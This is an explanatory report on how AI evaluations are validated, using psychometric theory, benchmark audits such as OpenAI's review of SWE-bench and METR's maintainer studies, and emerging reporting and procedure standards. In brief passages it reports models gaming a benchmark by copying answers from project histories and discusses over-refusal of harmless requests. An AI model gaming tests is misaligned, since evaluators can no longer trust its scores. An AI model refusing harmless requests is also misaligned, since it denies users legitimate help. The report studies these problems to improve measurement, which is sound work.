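# Standards for validating AI model evaluations and the costs of pass-fail thresholds

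## What an AI evaluation is and what it means to validate one

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, used to support a claim about what an AI model or system can do, such as write software or break into computer networks, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies to users. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

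A developer may postpone a model's release, or train the model to refuse certain requests, because of its evaluation scores. Validating an evaluation means finding out whether its scores justify such decisions. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score, and a validation study gathers that evidence. People who evaluate AI have no shared procedure for doing this. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

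### Who runs evaluations and what rests on them

Developers test their own models, and some have written the tests into policy. OpenAI uses its results to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. For its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The result could block even internal use of the model. OpenAI also set Astra to refuse a broader range of hacking-related requests from accounts it judged to be higher-risk.

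Academics also build and run benchmarks. Third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer, test models before or after release. The head of one nonprofit told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one of the firm's hacking suites, up from 17% for the preceding model. Developers mostly set the terms on which outsiders work. SecureBio had agreed on five business days with Astra before the model's release but got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to a voluntary standard in the field.

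Governments have their own institutes. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all give it access to models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and both countries belong to a ten-member international network of such institutes.

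Most of this is voluntary. In September 2026 six large companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, though no law required it. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework a month later, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). But Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Other states have passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are approved outside bodies that assess AI systems.

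### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 100 software-engineering tasks unaided. Each step in this hypothetical case has a real counterpart.

An evaluation starts with a claim the developer wants to check, here that a new model can do a software engineer's work without help. This matters because a model that can build useful programs alone can probably build harmful ones alone. The ability or tendency a test is meant to measure is called its construct, which in this case is software-engineering skill. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators define the construct precisely before they test anything and state what they have left out. This is difficult because they must settle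 questions such as whether software engineering includes deciding what to build or keeping a system running for a year.

The next step is to write or find a hundred tasks that can represent all of software engineering. SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 500 tasks taken from the records of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the code as it stood before a human fixed the bug.

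The evaluators then fix the model version, whether it can run its own code or search the web, and how long it may work. They report these details with the result. If the developer later updates the model, the score still describes the old version, and Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators review their findings after each such change. Even a single version may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it.

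Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power. It matters most when a test is meant to catch a dangerous ability, because a clumsy prompt makes a model look weaker than it is. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published under its former name, lists the institute's methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, giving the model extra training, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they report, however, the score overstates the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keep the rest for the final result. The developer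 in the example would then have at most 30 of its 100 tasks left to report. To report all 100, it would need separate tasks for tuning.

Then a computer scores the work. In SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI describes it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of automatic checks that the model never sees. One set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, which catches fixes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every check passes. Where automatic checks can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, human experts grade the answers, or another language model does so with a marking guide.

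Suppose the model completes 43 of the 100 tasks. The developer publishes this score in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, often with few details of how it obtained the score. A threshold is a value fixed in advance at which a test result changes a verdict or triggers a duty. In this example the threshold is 50, so the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

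### Four questions about a score of 43

Someone who hears that the model "passed an independent evaluation" might think this answers any one of four questions, each of which requires different evidence.

- Did the evaluators run the test as specified? They did if they used the right model version and the permitted tools, set all 100 tasks and left the scoring program alone. An outsider can check this from the logs.
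- Would a repeat give the same result? Reliability is how closely a test's results agree when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Language models vary from run to run, even at settings meant to remove the randomness, so the evaluators have to run the test several times to find out.
- Does the result support the claim? This is the question of validity, and the test's own score cannot answer it. Someone has to look at what the tasks demand and compare the scores with other evidence of the same skill.
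- Is the model good enough, or in this case weak enough to go without the extra safeguards? The answer depends on how much risk people will accept. A better test can inform that choice but cannot make it for them.

Validity gets overlooked. Kalkar and colleagues write that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly does not show that the method can support the intended claim. For a benchmark score to be valid, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) requires both reliability, meaning consistent scoring, and evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

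Suppose that the evaluators in the example followed the procedure correctly, and that two further runs gave 42 and 44. The tasks themselves could still be faulty. In 2026, OpenAI reviewed the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some of the checks rejected working code because it did not match details that the instructions had never mentioned. In one case, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden check required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail (*OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, The Decoder).

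If 30 of the developer's 100 tasks were broken in this way, no model that followed the instructions could score above 70. The 43 successes would all have come from the 70 sound tasks, a success rate of 61%, which is over half. The developer would have made a false clearance, which is a verdict that a model is below a danger threshold when it is at or above it. Repeating the test would not reveal the mistake, because the faulty checks reject the same correct work every time.

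That is the extreme case. Real faults can make a benchmark reject correct work or accept incorrect work, and some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had checks so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, these models must have passed a fair number of the broken ones, through luck, thin checks or some other route. One known route is copying. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after it found some models taking the answers from the projects' own histories.

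Errors that inflate a model's score can produce a false alarm, a verdict that the model has reached a danger threshold when it is still below it. METR (2026) measured one source of such errors. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 code changes by AI models without being told who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug. The maintainers' judgments were also noisy, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. After METR corrected for this, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic checks. In the running example, a gap of that size would lower a model's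 score from 60 to 36, which is below the threshold.

Whether 60 is the wrong score depends on what the developer is claiming. The score may be fair if the claim is only that the model can write code that passes a project's checks. If the claim is that the model can do an engineer's job unaided, the maintainers' view matters a good deal. METR does not treat its result as a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human would get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

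### Why mature fields validate a method apart from using it

A doctor who orders a cholesterol test relies on earlier work by other people. An inspector can check that the laboratory followed the set procedure for the blood sample, and the laboratory can measure the same sample twice and compare the readings. Neither check shows whether cholesterol is related to heart disease. Researchers established that separately by following thousands of people for years and recording who fell ill. Medical bodies also had to decide how high is too high, and they have revised that decision.

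A laboratory can't repeat the long studies behind a diagnostic test for each patient, and it doesn't need to, because one body of evidence serves everyone who uses the test. An AI evaluator with four days to assess an unreleased model is in much the same position. It can run a method that somebody has already validated, but it has no time to find out whether the method works. A developer waiting to release a model also has a stake in the result, so it is badly placed to decide what the score means after seeing it.

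Regulators in other fields explicitly ask for this evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that calls for data showing that each laboratory procedure manufacturers use to test their drugs is suitable for its intended purpose. Work on methods also continues after a test is in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of car crashworthiness in Europe, which expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, so a car that did well by the old measure could do badly by the new one.

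In AI, the two jobs have mostly been run together, or the validation has not been done. A review by Bean and colleagues, cited in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), found that slightly under half of 445 language-model benchmarks were published with no reported validation, neither a written justification nor data. Britain's institute said in its early account that the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. About two years later, the Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), still called it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The international network's guide covers the process from the first statement of purpose to the storage of logs and tells evaluators to consider validity when they choose a test, but it does not cover interpreting the results.

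Checking the tasks once, before release, may not be enough either. For SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, OpenAI had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. It later audited 138 of these that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs each, and found material flaws in 59% of them, or about 82 of the 500. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, which meant that the models had seen those tasks in training. By the time OpenAI announced these findings in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, SWE-bench Verified scores had been standard in the release reports of new models for a year and a half. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the second audit.

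## What it takes for a score to support a claim

A developer could use an audit like OpenAI's to find and repair every faulty task in its set of 100 and still have a poor guide to whether a model can do a software engineer's job. The tasks might all be small bug fixes, or the model might have done better with a different prompt. To check whether the score supports its claim, the developer has to write down each assumption that leads from "43 out of 100" to "this model can go without the extra safeguards" and look for evidence against each one. Psychologists began developing this method in the 1950s to validate tests of people.

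### How validation became an argument

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. The familiar method was to compare the scores with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the test's user cares about. For example, a block-arranging test is useful to an employer if it predicts who will do the job well, even if the employer doesn't care about arranging blocks. But for a quality such as anxiety, there is no criterion that everyone accepts. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that researchers check many predictions about such a test instead of one.

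Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) That is enough to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. In further imagined results, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but have almost no relation to social class or career aims. A test of ambition should show some relation to class and career aims, so ambition is a poor explanation of the scores.

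A nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl called it, is the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test gains support when its scores match the network's predictions and loses support when they don't.

Evidence supports a claim to a degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on that degree. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the consistent differences in scores have nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, then tentatively at least 36% of the differences do reflect creativity. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, likewise treated validity as a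 matter of degree that later findings can raise or lower.

Textbooks had divided validity into separate types, and a test's publisher could pick the one easiest to show. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued instead for a single judgment based on all the evidence about what a score means. He also named two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or something outside the construct can raise or lower scores. Both happen in software benchmarks. A set of bug fixes leaves out design work. A hidden check that demands two spaces makes a task harder for reasons unrelated to engineering, and a fix that the model saw in training makes a task easier.

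Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that this gives "validity" two incompatible meanings, since support for what a score means is different from support for using it. Separating the two helps the developer, which has to settle what a score of 43 means before it decides how much risk to accept.

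Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned these ideas into a procedure. The evaluator sets out the inferences that lead from test responses to a decision, lists the assumptions behind each, and asks whether they are plausible and fit together. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the approach, pairs each inference with the kinds of evidence that bear on it, such as how the evaluators trained the raters or chose the sample of tasks. In the developer's case there are four inferences:

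- Scoring: the automatic checks correctly record which tasks the model completed.
- Generalisation: completing 43 of these 100 tasks means completing roughly 43% of all tasks of the same kind, give or take sampling error.
- Extrapolation: performance on tasks of this kind reflects performance on real engineering work.
- Decision: a model that performs at this level can go without the extra safeguards.

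In Kane's view, evaluators validate an interpretation or use of test scores, not the test itself. A set of 100 tasks could be a sound basis for comparing two models but a poor one for deciding that either is safe.

### Evidence for a test and evidence against it

Validity theorists distinguish several kinds of evidence. Each kind is only informative if some result could have counted against the test.

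| Kind of evidence | What it has to show | What would count against the developer's 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks represent all the work that the claim covers | Working engineers name major duties, such as design or long-term maintenance, that no task covers |
| Criterion | Scores match an independent measure of success, taken at the same time or later | Models with high scores do no better on companies' real projects than models with low scores |
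| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same construct | Another careful test of software engineering ranks the same models in a very different order |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other constructs | Scores follow a general-knowledge quiz as closely as they follow other engineering tests |

Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. Very close agreement can also be a bad sign. They would distrust an intelligence question whose results correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, since it would measure little except age.

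### The developer's argument, premise by premise

The developer wants to conclude that its model is too weak at engineering to need the safeguards, so it should worry most about anything that makes the model look weaker than it is. Its argument holds only if the scoring is right, the tasks are a fair sample of the work, the elicitation is sufficient, and the test conditions resemble use.

METR has tested the scoring premise twice by asking people to judge code that automatic checks had already scored. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human authors' checks. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the checks, but all four included too few tests, and one did not work properly. METR estimated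 that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, whereas the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. The model had therefore done much of the work even on submissions that failed the stricter standard.

The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is the source of the 24-point gap between maintainers and automatic checks. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR corrected for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human-written fixes. Without this correction, the gap was 35 points. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, from three of its 12 projects, and the maintainers reviewed the code without the automatic tools they normally use.

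Both studies suggest that automatic checks are too lenient as a measure of finished work. That makes a high score weaker proof of skill, but it doesn't weaken the developer's argument, because if some of the 43 successes were really failures, the model is even less capable than its score suggests.

Some of the 57 failures might be good work that the checks rejected, which would make the score too low. METR had maintainers review a small number of failed submissions, covering 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task, or 3.7%. At that rate, about two of the developer's 57 failures would be mistakes, and the corrected score would be 45. But the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would put the score at 54, above the threshold. OpenAI audited tasks that a stronger model kept failing and found flaws in 59% of them. The rate is probably this high because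 a strong model solves most of the sound tasks, so broken ones make up more of what is left. The developer can't use either figure for its own model and would have to examine that model's failures.

If people or language models grade the work, the developer also has to show that the graders agree more often than they would by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and 26 of them reported no statistic for this agreement. Even perfect agreement would not show that the grades are correct, since graders can all make the same mistake.

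Next, the tasks have to be representative of the work. The human fixes in METR's 2026 sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, while those in its 2025 sample changed more than 500. A hundred fixes of 17 lines each would be weak evidence of whether a model can plan a large program. The effect on the developer's argument depends on what the test leaves out. If it leaves out work that models find hard, the score of 43 overstates the model's skill and the clearance still holds. If it leaves out work that models find easy, perhaps writing small new programs from scratch, the score understates the model's skill.

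Sometimes benchmarks leave out a whole subject. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Almost all the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up or how reliably it performs. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help.

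The elicitation premise is harder to establish, because the developer has to show that nobody could have got a much better result. For the 2025 study, METR gave its agent basic tools and spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, and METR did not treat the 38% as an upper bound. The developer's best evidence would be a record of several serious attempts, with different tools, more tries per task and more computing power, in which the score levelled off well below 50. A rise from 43 to 49 with no sign of levelling off would be strong evidence against the premise.

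Finally, the test conditions have to resemble how people use the model. The developer might test a bare model through a programming interface, while its customers use a product that can search the web and remember earlier work. A person who wants harmful software would also not stop after one failed attempt, since they could tell the model what went wrong and ask again.

Researchers often have a language model play the customer, which can also distort results. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real ones in four countries. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points, more than the gap between 43 and 50, depending on which model played the shopper. The simulations also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

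Suppose that the developer has a good study behind every premise. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this may still not add up to a good argument, because the studies may concern different things. One study might show that the 100 tasks predict how a bare model does on new bug fixes. Another might show that a product built on the model does little damage at a company where engineers check all its code. Both could be correct, but the first result is about the model alone and the second is about the product plus its human reviewers. Someone would have to show that the first predicts the second. Reynolds puts the principle in symbols, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are two inferences, Warr means "is warranted", and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ means making the first inference and then the second:

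Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools look up documents before they answer. When researchers later tested the tools, they found invented material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

Doubts also accumulate. If each of the developer's four premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a similar rule for an evaluation's validity, under which losses of 30%, 20% and 25% at three stages leave 42% of the original signal. The paper offers this as a rough guide, and nobody can yet measure all three losses for a real benchmark. The stages are also unlikely to be independent, since one bad choice of tasks can cause losses at all three.

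### How published benchmarks measure up

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark designers provide this kind of evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for those about language-model benchmarks. This left 2,189 papers, which a language model cut to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 for full review and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

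Most of the papers (78%) defined what they set out to measure, although nearly half of those definitions covered contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their tasks only from data that was already available, which can limit a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so it is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers have little way of knowing whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

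The 53% of papers that reported some validation include weak cases. For instance, the reviewers accepted as validation an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. Stronger evidence was less common. About 35% of the papers compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 32% compared models with people, and 31% made a comparison with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers rated the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier and come from academic conferences, so the review doesn't cover the tests that developers and governments keep private. The review may make the field look better or worse than it is, but it is the broadest count there is of what benchmark designers report.

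Reading papers can show whether benchmark designers offered evidence, but showing whether the benchmarks work takes data. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared the resulting model rankings. Two benchmarks of the same concept should produce similar rankings (convergent evidence), and those rankings should be more alike than rankings from benchmarks of different concepts (discriminant evidence). The main analysis used 48 of the benchmarks, leaving out eight that barely separated the models or gave results that depended on the format of the prompt.

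The safety benchmarks often failed the convergent test. Among benchmarks of bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model could be among the best on one bias benchmark and among the worst on another. The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. They correlated with one another, but reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks.

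An analysis of individual answers gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted held-back answers, first assuming that each model had a single ability behind both benchmarks and then assuming that it had two. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming two abilities raised the score by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks of the same concept and 0.032 for safety benchmarks of the same concept. So safety benchmarks that share a label seem to have less in common than capability benchmarks that do.

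Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they tested the same concept. Messick would have called variation due to the scoring method irrelevant to the construct.

One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a gain in reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

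Over-refusal tests are among the benchmarks that did well. Researchers created them to catch models that refuse harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal tests miss. If both kinds of test measure what they should, a very cautious model will do well on ordinary refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests, and the data showed this.

The weak agreement among bias benchmarks may mean that "bias" covers several unrelated tendencies, each of which a benchmark could measure well. The strong agreement among capability benchmarks may come from general ability, even if the benchmarks measure different things, just as taller children in a school know more words because they are older. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, and they excluded benchmarks that need more than a single exchange with the model, such as SWE-bench. But their findings held for both older and newer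 models, and they are a good reason not to rely on a benchmark's name to tell what it measures.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Some benchmarks that fall short are still worth keeping. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting from the claim and asking what evidence it needs. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then asks whether the test measured that same thing. If it didn't, the evaluator has to say whether the link between what the test measured and what the claim is about is direct or runs through a construct. The wider the gap between the two, the more evidence the claim needs.

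If a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, we need little more evidence to claim that it can also answer textbook algebra questions, since the two draw on similar techniques. We need much more to claim that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adapting to new situations, which the contest hardly tests.

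Salaudeen and colleagues use five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results carry over to other settings) and consequential (what happens when people act on them). The claim determines which forms need evidence. A developer needs little beyond correct scoring to say that its model completed 43 of these 100 tasks. It needs evidence from other projects to say that the model would do about as well on bug fixes there. It must address all the questions about content, elicitation and conditions of use to claim that the model can't do an engineer's job. A developer without enough evidence for a broader claim can still make a narrower one.

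Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by members of the same team, reduces the method to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It applies them to GPQA, a respected benchmark of difficult science questions, and concludes that people often use good scores on it to support inflated claims about reasoning. The framework helps expose overreaching claims, but it is less useful for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. It doesn't specify how much evidence is needed for a given gap between what was tested and what is claimed, so two careful evaluators could disagree.

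### Whether prediction is enough

Some people would rather avoid constructs altogether, because arguing over whether a test measures "software-engineering skill" can seem pointless if its scores predict the outcomes people care about. Cronbach and Meehl faced this objection from the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who had called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion.

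Anastasi's view is right for some uses. A company that wants a model to fix bugs in its own code can test several models on last year's bugs and see which does best. It can later check whether the choice worked out, and it needs no theory of engineering skill to do so.

The developer, by contrast, wants to prevent serious harm from a new model but has no record of such harm from earlier models to compare with their scores. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about counsellors, who often have to predict how someone will behave in a situation that no study has covered. They then rely on what researchers have learned about anxiety in general.

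The criterion may also be no better than the test. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than a test score. METR used maintainers' judgments as the criterion for the automatic checks, but the maintainers turned down about a third of the fixes their own projects had once accepted. A field can start from a rough criterion and later overrule it. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and now trust the thermometer when the two differ.

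Scores can also stop predicting performance without warning. If a benchmark's tasks enter the training data, models' scores may rise while their performance on new work stays the same. An evaluator who knows only that scores used to predict performance has no reason to expect this, but one who has a view about which skills the tasks require can anticipate the problem and test for it with new tasks.

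### Whether a construct needs a network

If evaluators do need constructs, they have to say what the constructs mean, and there is a dispute about how. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends Cronbach and Meehl's original answer against two rivals. The first is from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower behaviour. The second, Messick and Kane's approach, covers how to justify an inference from a score but offers little help in deciding what reasoning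 is.

Freiesleben wants researchers to design the network before they write any test. For reasoning, they could use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human abilities that divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and relates it to other abilities. They would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check it against the theory across many models. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. When the data and the theory conflict, either could be wrong, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first because their design is still immature.

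There are serious objections to this. The theory describes people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in language models, as Freiesleben accepts. Borsboom doubts that a network can determine what a psychological term refers to, and holds that no correlation is large enough to show that a test measures its construct. Even in psychology, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

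The advice should be easier to follow with AI than with people, because the same models can take any number of tests without getting tired. Desai and colleagues have already collected much of the data that a network would need, but their results also show how hard the network would be to interpret. When reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models alike, the rankings alone can't show whether the benchmarks are bad or the two abilities are less distinct in language models than in people.

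Reynolds replies to Freiesleben that many arguments about AI systems don't require a definition of reasoning. A law firm that wants to know whether a tool makes mistakes in its memos can measure the mistakes. Even an excellent network would not show that the firm's lawyers catch them. But Reynolds agrees that anyone who claims a model can reason needs support for that claim, possibly from a network. Their positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and how much theory is necessary depends on the claim.

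The developer would need only a very small network. Its promise of safeguards assumes that a model good at building useful software will also be good at building harmful software. This is a relation between two constructs, and evaluators can test it by giving a range of models both the 100 tasks and a set of hacking challenges. If models that score in the forties on the tasks do well on the hacking challenges, a score of 43 is no reason to leave out the safeguards, however accurately it measures engineering skill.

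## How evaluators agree on standards without a shared way to validate tests

A developer that wanted to justify its reading of a score of 43 would find plenty of published guidance for evaluators from companies, government institutes and academics, who agree on a good deal. Most of this guidance covers how to run a test or describe it afterwards, and much less covers how to find out whether the result supports a claim. The standards fall into three kinds, and each would require something different of the developer.

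- A reporting standard lists what evaluators should disclose. The developer would publish the model version, the prompts, the time limit and the number of attempts along with the score.
- A procedure standard sets out how to run a test. The developer might have to run each task five times and tune its prompts on a separate set of tasks.
- A validation standard sets out what evidence people need before they rely on a score for a particular claim. It might require engineers to read all 57 failed submissions, and state how many wrongly rejected ones would be too many for the developer to call its model "below 50".

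A developer could disclose everything and follow every step with a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Standards for reporting

*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template in which people who assess someone else's model state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports it examines leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the type of access they had. These details affect how much weight a report deserves. For example, a reader of SecureBio's findings on GPT-6 Astra would want to know that SecureBio had four days with the model.

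Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives general principles for disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The principles are meant to apply to developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and academics, though ISED accepts that disclosure will vary because these groups have different interests.

Forms like these only help if people fill them in, and earlier ones saw little use. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, therefore built a system that fills in much of the form automatically from existing databases and records exactly what each score refers to. For example, someone might read that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks. The card shows that this is the accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, in a collection run by Artificial Analysis.

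The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, so it also shows how much people usually disclose. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some of the missing settings may be in system cards that nobody has added to the databases, so actual disclosure could be a little better.

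The framework lists validity among the subjects evaluators should address when they describe a test's design, but every field is optional. An evaluator can leave this one blank and still produce an acceptable card, although readers can at least take the blank as a warning.

### Standards for procedure

Developers began writing down common procedures before there was much science behind them. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a series on the practices its member firms were converging on. It admitted in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. OpenAI issued a playbook for third-party evaluations in May 2026.

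The most detailed public documents come from governments. NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run tests. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, so it is mainly a procedure standard, with some standards for reporting. It recommends that evaluators quantify their uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice.

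The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held workshops in San Diego in 2025 as it worked towards its guidance. In February 2026 it published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had left open, as NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July it published the full guidance, which builds on NIST's draft and adds detail for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation.

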